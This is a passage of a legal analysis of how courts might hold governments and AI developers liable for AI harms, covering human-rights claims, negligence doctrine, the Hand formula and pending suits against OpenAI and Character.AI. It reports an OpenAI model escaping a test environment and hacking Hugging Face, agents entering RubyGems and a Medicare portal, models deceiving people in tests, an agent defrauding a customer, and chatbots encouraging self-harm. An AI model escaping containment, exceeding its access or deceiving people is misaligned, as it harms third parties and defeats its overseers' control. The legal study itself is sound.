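A government in the European Union would first cite the AI Act, which already makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks. The claimants could reply that the Act does not require a licence before release, and that the European Court of Human Rights says rules for dangerous activities must cover licensing. But states have wide discretion over how they regulate, and a court could well decide that supervision and fines are an acceptable alternative. The claimants would do better to show that nobody enforces the Act, or that it leaves a gap. For example, it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it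 may not cover a system that escapes during development.

The government could also argue that EU law prevents it from doing more. The Netherlands could not use this defence in *Urgenda*, because EU climate law lets member states set stricter targets. The AI Act, by contrast, is meant to create uniform rules across the EU, and it generally stops member states from adding their own restrictions on matters it covers. It also gives the European Commission, not national governments, the power to supervise general-purpose models. In *Bosphorus v Ireland* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that it would presume a state respects the Convention when it merely carries out its duties under EU law, unless the protection of rights is manifestly deficient. The claimants cannot sue the EU in that court instead, because the EU has not joined the Convention.

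The United Kingdom is therefore a more promising defendant. It is bound by the Convention but not by the AI Act, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, however, British courts cannot treat a failure to propose or pass a law as a breach of human rights. The claimants could ask a British court to make the government use powers it already has, but they would have to go to the European Court to seek new legislation.

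Any government could also argue that the science is disputed, which may be its best defence. In the Dutch and Swiss cases, the governments accepted the main findings of climate science. The nearest equivalent to those findings for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts first published in 2025 with the backing of some 30 countries. It describes disagreements among experts as well as evidence of danger, and it does not recommend specific policies, so a judge could not find a minimum standard in it like the 25% in *Urgenda*.

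The Naples case does not fully answer this objection. The doubt there was about what the waste had done to particular people, not whether the waste existed. Experts disagree about whether some AI dangers exist at all, especially the danger that a system will escape human control. But Öneryıldız did not depend on a worldwide scientific consensus, because one expert report had warned of an explosion at that particular tip. An AI claim would be strongest if it rested on a similarly specific warning, such as a government test showing that a particular model gives useful help with a weapon and that its safeguards are easy to bypass.

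If the evidence is weaker than that, the claimants could ask only that the government investigate the danger and publish its findings. The European Court's environmental decisions require governments to carry out appropriate studies before making complex decisions about risk, and to give the public access to the conclusions. A court could grant this request without deciding which experts are right. The government would probably resist publishing details that could help someone build a weapon, but it could release a summary.

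Finally, the government might say that it has no control over a developer in California, but it does control what companies sell on its own territory, and the European Court does not let a state excuse itself by pointing to other states. In climate cases, however, that rule depends partly on the fact that every tonne of emissions adds to warming. A testing rule in Denmark would do nothing to stop an attacker abroad from using an American model to start an epidemic that reached Denmark. The claimants could ask for measures that work at home whatever happens abroad, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or preparing hospitals for an outbreak, but these would not impose a duty of care on the developer.

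Even a strong claim could take too long. The Italian applicants applied to the European Court in 2014 and 2015 and won in 2025. *Urgenda* took about six years from filing to final judgment. A frontier model is usually obsolete long before that, so claimants would need to challenge the system of regulation rather than the release of a single model.

### Why US federal law largely closes this route

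American federal courts do not recognise a general constitutional right to protection by the government. The leading case is *DeShaney v Winnebago County* (1989). County social workers had received repeated reports that a father was beating his four-year-old son, but left the boy with him. The father then beat him again, causing permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits what the state may do to people, but does not oblige it to protect them from each other.

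There are exceptions for people in state custody and, in many federal courts, for dangers that officials create. The second exception is narrow, and a claimant would have to show much more than government encouragement of the AI industry. In *Juliana v United States*, 21 young people argued that the federal government had knowingly promoted fossil fuels. In 2020 an appeal court accepted this but held that federal judges had no power to order or supervise a national plan to phase out emissions.

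Human-rights treaties do not give people a way to make the United States regulate AI through its courts. The country has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to life, but it declared that people cannot enforce the treaty's rights directly in American courts. Some state constitutions offer more protection. Young people in Montana won a climate case in 2024 because the state's constitution guarantees a "clean and healthful environment", though that wording would be of little use in a case about a dangerous AI model.

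Claimants can sometimes force a federal agency to act if Congress has given it a duty to do so. In *Massachusetts v EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, so the Environmental Protection Agency could not refuse to regulate them for reasons unrelated to that law. Claimants seeking AI regulation would need a similar statute, and Congress has not given any agency a comparable duty to regulate frontier models.

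## Negligence claims against AI developers

Americans are unlikely to succeed in using the courts to make the federal government regulate AI, so most who want a court's help must sue a developer. They can do so without courts creating a new duty of care. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only tort that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the common law many judges follow, treats a duty of care as the normal rule when conduct creates a risk of physical harm.

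Milieudefensie needed human-rights law, UN guidelines and climate science to persuade Dutch judges that Shell owed the public a duty of care. In the United States, someone physically injured by a chatbot can presume that a duty exists, and the developer has to argue for an exception, of which several are well established.

### Where the duty stops

Developers are most likely to be exempted from a duty of care when someone else did the harm. Judges sometimes refuse to recognise a duty in such cases because they think liability would be bad policy. For example, car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences, although some buyers will foreseeably drive badly. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree about liability for AI misuse, as they have about whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings.

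A case about anthrax, by contrast, supports imposing a duty. After Robert Stevens died in the anthrax attacks of 2001, his widow sued the federal government, alleging that the anthrax had come from a poorly secured laboratory. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that a laboratory that keeps such material owes the public a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. A frontier model resembles the car in that nearly all its users want help with ordinary tasks, and it resembles the anthrax in that a few may want help with a weapon.

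The duty also does not generally require people to rescue or warn others. A passer-by may legally walk past a drowning stranger. In *Brown v USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's Supreme Court confirmed that someone who did not create a danger need not protect others from it, unless they have a special relationship with the victim or with the person who poses the danger. The best-known example is the relationship between therapist and patient. In *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist had the campus police detain him, but they released him, nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

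Much therefore depends on whether the developer created the danger. A chatbot that encourages a user to attack someone has arguably made an attack more likely, so the ordinary duty applies. If the user mentions a plan and the chatbot refuses to help, the developer looks more like the passer-by. OpenAI relies on a similar distinction in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It denies that it could have known the gunman's plans or had a duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

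A claimant could compare the developer to a therapist, since people confide in chatbots. But a therapist has agreed to care for a particular patient and is trained to judge whether a threat is serious, whereas a developer has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom describe violence only because they are writing fiction. A claimant could also cite the rule that someone who begins a rescue must carry it out with care, since OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might report users to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat to others. But the victim would usually have to show that somebody relied on this policy or that it increased the danger, which is difficult for a stranger who had never heard of it.

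Purely financial loss is another exception. A person whose arm is broken can claim lost wages, but someone who loses only money usually cannot sue for negligence unless they had a contract or some other close connection with the defendant. In 2015 a leak at a gas storage field near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the gas company owed those businesses no duty to prevent purely economic loss. Many shops that lost sales in a cyberattack on a payment system could likewise be unable to recover their losses from an AI developer, even if the developer had carelessly helped the attacker.

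American courts are similarly cautious about emotional harm. They allow claims by people who were themselves in danger of physical injury, by close relatives who saw the injury happen, and by a few other groups. In 2011 a New Jersey court rejected a claim by vegetarians distressed that a restaurant had served them meat. This limit matters in three of the seven suits that families and users filed against OpenAI on 6 November 2025. Four of the suits were about deaths, but these three were about people who survived and said that ChatGPT had fed their delusions or otherwise damaged their mental health.

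### Why Ramakrishnan favours negligence

Most scholars who write about AI liability favor a stricter standard than negligence. Ramakrishnan thinks many of them had narrow systems in mind, such as self-driving cars. Special rules for products or dangerous activities were designed for particular kinds of conduct, but the same foundation model can tutor students and write code. The duty of reasonable care is not limited to any one kind of conduct, so it can apply across the model's uses.

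It can also apply before a model reaches any customer. Product liability generally requires that someone sold or commercially distributed a product. Ramakrishnan gives examples of harm that it would miss, or might miss, but that negligence could reach:

- **Theft:** a developer protects its model's weights badly, and an employee steals them and uses the model to kill people. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it.
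- **Open release:** a developer publishes the weights online for no commercial reason and without proper tests, and the model induces a teenager to self-harm.
- **Outside testing:** a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release, but gives a copy to a testing firm without checking the firm properly. Someone there steals the model and misuses it.
- **Internal use:** a developer uses an unreleased model to find customers on message boards. The model encourages a man's psychotic beliefs about his brother, and the man attacks him.

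Internal use may become the most important of these, because developers use their strongest models to speed up their own research before the public can try them. In July 2026, during internal use, an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Ramakrishnan's other main reason for preferring negligence is that it accounts for benefits to the rest of society. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into an online wallet and steal the money. If developers had to pay for every harm they made possible, this one would pay for the theft and might respond by offering worse lessons to everyone. Under negligence, it pays only if a reasonable developer would have acted differently. Likewise, if a university adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases, does the work badly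 and harms a patient, the university may be liable, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to expect carelessness.

This flexibility makes the result of a case harder to predict. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts may need to narrow the duty in many situations, and does not say how far developers should be liable for misuse, which is the most important question for someone who fears an AI-assisted weapon.

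### A duty based on what the model did

Ramakrishnan also admits that some victims cannot recover their losses under present law. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds a customer. Because the customer has lost only money, the developer probably owed them no duty of care, however careless it was. Ramakrishnan compares this with a stock trader who lets a pet parrot escape. If a stranger hears the parrot talk about share prices, buys shares and loses money, the trader is not liable. Existing doctrine treats the developer much like the trader, although most people would see an obvious difference.

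The proposed remedy is a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts, such as fraud, if a human performed them. This would be narrower than a duty to prevent all financial or emotional harm, which could make a developer liable for withdrawing a chatbot that its users had grown to love.

A 2023 decision by New York's highest court offers some precedent for such claims. The court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible, even though the loss was purely financial. The judges stressed that the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan argues that an AI developer is more closely connected to the wrong than the bank was, because the developer made the agent, while the bank only hired the employee. But the bank case depended on warning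 signs about one person. A developer that knows its models sometimes deceive people in tests has a more general warning, which another court might not consider enough.

The Hugging Face attack shows why this gap matters. Ramakrishnan describes a similar case in which a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, and the company spends a lot of money investigating and securing its systems. A human who did the same might have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but ordinary tort law offers the company no compensation. If Hugging Face's only losses were the costs of investigating and securing its systems, it too might have no negligence claim without a new duty.

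### Inferring carelessness from bad behaviour

Even if the developer owed a duty, the claimant still has to prove it was careless. That usually means obtaining company documents and paying experts to explain them. Ramakrishnan points out that such experts are scarce. Many independent evaluators used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them and depend on them for access to models.

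Courts have long had a way to deal with a similar problem. In an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what the people upstairs had done wrong, but the court let the accident itself count as evidence of negligence, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows if people handle them carefully. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

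Ramakrishnan proposes a behavioural malfunction doctrine for AI. If the claimant showed that the model did something clearly wrong, such as urging a user to commit suicide, the judge would let the case go to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. The jury could find the developer negligent but would not have to, and the developer could present evidence of its tests and safeguards. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

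Courts would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. They could ask whether the behaviour would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, whether it violated a clear expectation of safety, or whether it went against the developer's intentions. Not every harmful answer would qualify. Ramakrishnan imagines a lawyer who truthfully tells a chatbot that he is researching AI liability, asks how it might answer a depressed user, and learns the heights of nearby bridges. If he later uses that information to kill himself, it is much less clear that the model did anything wrong.

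The comparison with the barrel is imperfect because careful warehouse workers can almost always prevent a barrel from falling, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a model behave well in every conversation. Even a careful developer's model will sometimes do something terrible, so a jury that inferred negligence from a single conversation could hold a company liable for a fault that no company can eliminate. The inference is fairer if the model misbehaves over weeks of conversation, or if the developer could easily have tested for the behaviour.

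The doctrine would also do little to help victims of deliberate misuse. If a terrorist hides the purpose of a question about viruses, a human scientist who answers it has probably committed no crime. By the same test, a model that gives the same answer has not malfunctioned. The victims would have to prove in the ordinary way that the developer should have tested the model more thoroughly or restricted who could use it.

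### The Hand formula

American judges have a well-known way to think about how much care is reasonable, which comes from *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew was moving barges in New York harbour when one of them, the *Anna C*, broke loose. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge and sank it. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

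Hand said that the answer depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happened (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A person is at fault for omitting a precaution if:

B < P × L

He decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because the harbour was busy and the barges were constantly being moved.

Suppose an AI developer faces a 1 in 500 chance each year that its model will cause $50 billion of damage. Its expected loss is $50 billion divided by 500, or $100 million a year. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year would reduce the chance to 1 in 1,000 and the expected loss to $50 million. Because the safeguard prevents $50 million in expected loss for $20 million, a developer that leaves it out is at fault.

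The result depends on the estimate of the risk. If the yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 5,000 and the safeguard reduced it to 1 in 10,000, the expected saving would be $5 million, and the developer could reasonably do without the safeguard. At these prices, the safeguard is worth buying only if it cuts the yearly chance by more than 1 in 2,500. No such disaster has happened, so nobody can measure this small probability from past cases, and each side would hire experts to argue for its own figure.

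Common harms are easier to estimate. In October 2025 OpenAI said that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Such conversations are therefore routine, although the figure does not measure how often the chatbot makes matters worse. A company can repeatedly test how its chatbot handles them and see whether a safeguard works.

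The burden includes both the price of the safeguard and the legitimate work it prevents. A model that refuses all questions about software flaws hinders criminals, but also the engineers who want to repair those flaws. Ramakrishnan's argument about benefits to society belongs on the burden side of the formula, and a developer would probably spend much of a trial on it.

Most jurors are never shown the formula. Under California's standard instruction, negligence is a failure to use reasonable care, and jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Lawyers can still argue about cost and risk, but a jury may have little sympathy for a company that put a dollar value on a death and chose not to spend the money to prevent it.

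### Why common practice is not a defence

Hand also decided the 1932 tugboat case, *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 the *Hooper* and another tug were towing barges of coal up the east coast when a storm off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Forecasters had broadcast a warning by radio, and other tugs on the route had heard it and taken shelter. The two tugs had no working receivers, and their owner said most tug companies did not provide them.

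Hand rejected this defence. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He held that the tugs were unseaworthy without receivers, so their owner had to share responsibility for the loss.

A claimant who relies on this rule against an AI developer has a stronger case if another developer has already taken the precaution. In April 2026, Anthropic delayed the public release of a model because it was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If a rival released an equally capable model without a similar delay and criminals used it, the victims could cite Anthropic's delay as evidence that waiting was practical. The rival could answer that one developer's caution does not establish a standard, and that its own safeguards were better.

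The analogy is limited because a radio was a finished device with an obvious benefit, while many AI safety measures are experimental. A court might not find a developer negligent for declining to use a measure that experts still doubted.

### Company frameworks, state laws and the White House accord

A claimant can show a jury the promises in a developer's safety framework as evidence that the company knew about a danger and thought it could reduce it. But American courts generally do not let a company's own rules define reasonable care. In *Wal-Mart Stores v Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told the jury that the store's employee manual could show how much care was reasonable. Indiana's Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong, because a company may hold its staff to a higher standard than the law requires, and courts should not discourage that.

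California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of these promises more weight. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if they fail to do either. The law does not let injured people sue for breaches of a framework, but they may be able to cite a breach in a negligence claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

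That condition limits how much SB 53 can help in negligence claims. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A family suing over one suicide would therefore gain little from it, while the victims of a large cyberattack would gain more, particularly if the developer had promised a test and skipped it. But each company writes its own framework, so a developer that makes few commitments is less likely to have broken one. In that case, the victims could cite the legislature's statement, which Ramakrishnan quotes, that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

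New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to write and publish safety plans. According to Ramakrishnan, both laws cover the danger that a model acting without meaningful human oversight will do something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. This would help anyone asking a court to adopt the proposed new duty, because two legislatures have already described the danger in those terms.

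Two other Californian laws deal with more familiar harms. SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which are designed to act like friends or partners, and lets some injured users sue. AB 316 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but claimants must still prove duty, breach and causation.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker evidence than a statute, because its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. If one of these companies failed to hire an auditor, a claimant could argue that the company had accepted that audits were practical, and that its main competitors had arranged them. The claimant would still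 have to show that an audit would probably have found the problem.

A signatory could also cite the accord as evidence that it took reasonable care, because it met the standards agreed with the government. Courts usually treat compliance with even binding rules as evidence of care, not proof, unless a legislature has said otherwise, so compliance with a voluntary accord should not be enough on its own. But it might help persuade a jury, especially if the claimant could not name another precaution the company should have taken.

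Ramakrishnan would give such promises a larger role, arguing that developers who made earlier commitments to the US government and others should not be able to deny that they owe a duty. The argument is that governments obtained those commitments partly to protect potential victims, and may have put off regulation because of them. This stretches the usual rule that the person suing must have relied on the promise, since few victims of an AI accident will have read the accord.

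A developer that investigates a danger and records what it finds may be giving future claimants their best evidence, and proof that it knew of a risk can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. A company that cares only about money might therefore prefer not to investigate. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could increase damages against developers that fail to investigate harms or employ independent evaluators, but doubts that this would be enough. In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. In the 2026 article, Ramakrishnan calls for regulation before harm occurs as well as tort liability, because dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

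### Garcia v Character Technologies

The first major ruling on a chatbot developer's liability came from a federal court in Florida. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to fictional characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google for negligence and wrongful death, among other claims. She alleged that the app had drawn him into an emotional and sexualised relationship and that its makers had failed to protect children.

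The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. In May 2025 Conway let most of Garcia's claims continue, including negligence, but dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. The founders and Google also remained in the case. Under Florida law, people owe a duty if their conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk, and Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to meet this test.

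The defendants argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The federal judge said that she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", because the defendants had not explained why words produced by a language model should qualify. Her decision was more cautious than the outright rejection suggested by the title *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, and the defendants could have raised their argument again later with more evidence.

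In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. So no jury decided whether the app had contributed to Setzer's death or whether its makers had been careless, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may find her ruling persuasive but do not have to follow it.

### The suits against OpenAI

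The largest group of private cases is against OpenAI. In *Raine v OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI was negligent in designing ChatGPT and in failing to warn about its dangers. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content but that nobody intervened. If true, this would help show that the danger was foreseeable and that OpenAI could feasibly have sent an alert or ended the conversation automatically. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says that the boy had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

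The family of Zane Shamblin, a young man who killed himself in 2025, makes similar allegations. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the family says that ChatGPT should have refused to continue conversations about self-harm, and that OpenAI should have had a better way to get users help in a crisis and should have warned them that they might become psychologically dependent. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes the affectionate farewell that ChatGPT allegedly sent Shamblin on the morning he died. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would suit such a case well, because the family could rely on the conversation itself as evidence of carelessness.

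In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve of the cases for one judge to manage together (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). More suits have followed, including five private suits from two days in October, four of which will probably join the group, and eight separate suits by state attorneys general (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

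A case about epilepsy may be a simpler test of negligence than those about suicide or murder. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT wrote a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. If they are right, no one committed a crime that led from the advice to her death, and she did not mean to harm herself. The parents would still have to prove that she followed the schedule, that it killed her and that a careful developer would have stopped ChatGPT from writing it.

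There are many cases, but judges have decided little in them so far. In April 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused to dismiss or pause *Lyons v OpenAI*, a case about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the allegation that ChatGPT had told him his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. OpenAI's request was about a similar case in a state court and did not concern whether it owed anyone a duty. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* explains that Seeborg let the federal case continue because he doubted that the state case would resolve it.

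In the same month, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked during a lawsuit by the woman who feared him, and to give her lawyers his chat logs. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued. The order did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI owed any of these claimants a duty of care or breached one.

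## Public nuisance, product liability and strict liability

Someone who cannot prove that a developer was careless may still have a claim. A public nuisance claim requires an unreasonable interference with a public right. A product liability claim requires a defective product, however careful its maker was. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities requires neither carelessness nor a defect. Claimants have brought nuisance and product liability claims against OpenAI, but applying strict liability for dangerous activities to AI is still mainly a proposal by scholars.

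### Why cities sued oil companies for public nuisance

From 2017, American cities and counties, including San Francisco, New York and Baltimore, brought public nuisance claims against oil companies. This kind of claim suited them because it concerns a condition that harms the public, such as flooded streets, so they did not have to show that petrol was defective. A government can also sue on behalf of all its residents. The usual remedy is abatement, which means removing the nuisance or paying for its removal. For a coastal city, that could include a fund for sea walls.

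In *American Electric Power v Connecticut* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act ruled out federal nuisance claims seeking to limit power companies' emissions. To avoid the same defeat, cities have based their newer suits on state law, and most of these suits challenge how oil companies marketed their fuel while allegedly hiding what they knew about climate change. The Supreme Court has agreed to decide in *Suncor v Boulder* whether federal law bars such claims.

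### What happened to the opioid claims

Suits over opioid painkillers show how judges treat nuisance claims about a lawful product. Oklahoma accused Johnson & Johnson of misleading doctors about the risk of addiction, and in 2019 a trial judge ordered the company to pay $465 million towards treatment and prevention. The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2021. It reasoned that selling a product rarely violates a public right, because each patient's injury is private. It also pointed out that a manufacturer does not control its product after the sale, and that nuisance law could leave it liable indefinitely.

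Two Ohio counties won about $650 million from CVS, Walgreens and Walmart, whose pharmacies had dispensed opioids. In December 2024 Ohio's Supreme Court held that the state's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims based on the sale of a product. This ruling depends on the wording of one statute, so it should matter less in other states than Oklahoma's ruling does.

Even so, by the time of the Ohio ruling, drug makers, distributors and pharmacies had agreed to pay more than $50 billion to settle opioid cases across the country. Some courts also accept nuisance claims about products. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing that it could poison children.

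The Oklahoma court's point about control is weak against most AI developers. OpenAI can change ChatGPT for every user overnight or suspend a dangerous user's account, whereas Johnson & Johnson could not change a pill in a patient's cupboard. A developer that publishes its model's weights, however, is in much the same position as Johnson & Johnson. The court's point about public rights is harder to answer. A court might see a thousand suicides as separate private tragedies, but an AI-assisted attack on a city's water supply would clearly affect a public right.

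### Florida's claim against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, four under the state's consumer-protection statute and the others including negligence, product liability and public nuisance. The case against Altman personally is that he chose which features to release and pushed out GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without enough safety review.

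Florida alleges in its nuisance count that ChatGPT interferes with the public's right to health, safety and peace. It says the chatbot encourages self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and causes addiction and cognitive decline, particularly among teenagers. It also says these harms have imposed severe costs on the state and its residents.

Florida may have to prove carelessness anyway. The nuisance count calls OpenAI's conduct unreasonable partly because the company offered ChatGPT "without reasonable care" and did not warn people about known risks. The state must also deal with Miami-Dade County's failed suit against gun makers. The trial judge held that a defendant is liable for a nuisance only if it controls the activity that creates it, and a Florida appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2001. Florida can answer that gun makers lose control of their guns once they sell them, while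 OpenAI still runs ChatGPT.

The complaint seeks money and an order to abate the nuisance, but it is vague about what abatement would involve. Its more specific requests concern parental consent for collecting young children's data and honest warnings about ChatGPT's risks. It also seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the consumer statute. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* estimates that these penalties could run into billions.

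In July the case was before Judge Aileen Cannon in federal court, as Breckenridge (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*. Florida wanted it back in state court and had said in its complaint that it was making no federal claims. A federal judge sent it back in September, according to Dickerson (2026) in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

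On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. It would also target the chatbot's use of first-person language and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. The state's evidence includes the Hugging Face attack, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. In its motion, Florida also argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed restraint and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

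An order about new models would come close to a general safety duty, but it would fit the nuisance count poorly. That count concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users and the people around them, while an agent that breaks into another company's computers causes a different kind of harm. A judge could reasonably grant some of the protections for children but refuse to restrict development.

The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post that relies on a Reuters report. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, and OpenAI can resume training unless a court orders it not to.

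### The other states and the nonprofits

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, for which Montana brings a claim under state privacy law. Iowa adds a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

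A deception claim is often easier to prove than a nuisance claim, because the state can compare what the company said with what it knew. But it may achieve less, because a company that loses can sometimes comply by changing its advertising without changing the product. Iowa's extra count could matter more for safety because it concerns how OpenAI tests its agents, which better advertising would not fix.

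Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, went much further on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco to block further development of frontier AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, by their lawyers Platkin, Harrow and Whitmer (2026), relies on a California statute against unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It objects to practices such as letting AI systems improve themselves and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint also calls the companies' conduct a public nuisance.

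California's lead paint decision is a useful precedent for the nonprofits, because they also accuse companies of knowingly creating a danger. They quote several leaders of the AI companies on the risk of catastrophe. But the paint companies had promoted one use of their product, and that use had already poisoned children. The nonprofits want to stop the development of a whole technology, largely because of harms that have not happened yet.

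### Whether a model is a product

If a bottle of lemonade explodes in a customer's hand, the bottler can be liable even if it inspected every bottle carefully. To use this rule against an AI developer, a claimant first has to persuade the court that a model is a product.

American courts generally do not apply product liability to ideas. In a 1991 case, two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court in California held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the information in the book was not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because they are technical tools, like a compass.

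ChatGPT can provide information like a book, such as when a user asks about mushrooms, or act as a tool, such as when a user asks an agent to manage a bank account. OpenAI argued in the suits over the Florida State University shooting that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let the product claims continue as far as they concerned defects in the Character.AI app, but not the ideas or expressions within it.

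Claimants also have reason to focus on design because Section 230, a federal statute, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects speech. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* explains that lawyers suing Meta and YouTube tried to avoid both obstacles by objecting to design features that allegedly addicted young people, rather than to the content those people saw. In a suit over the Florida shooting, a family similarly argues that ChatGPT reasons and communicates with its users, unlike a website that passively stores information.

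### What counts as a design defect

A product has a design defect if its intended design makes it unreasonably dangerous, as when a car's fuel tank sits where a minor collision will rupture it. Some courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask whether its risks outweigh its benefits, and often want the claimant to identify a safer design the maker could have used.

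The Florida Attorney General pleads both tests. The complaint says that ordinary users do not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. It also says that OpenAI could have built a chatbot without the features that caused harm. Some of the other alternatives it proposes are not designs, however. For example, it says OpenAI should have listened to its scientists and kept its safety research teams, which is an accusation of negligence.

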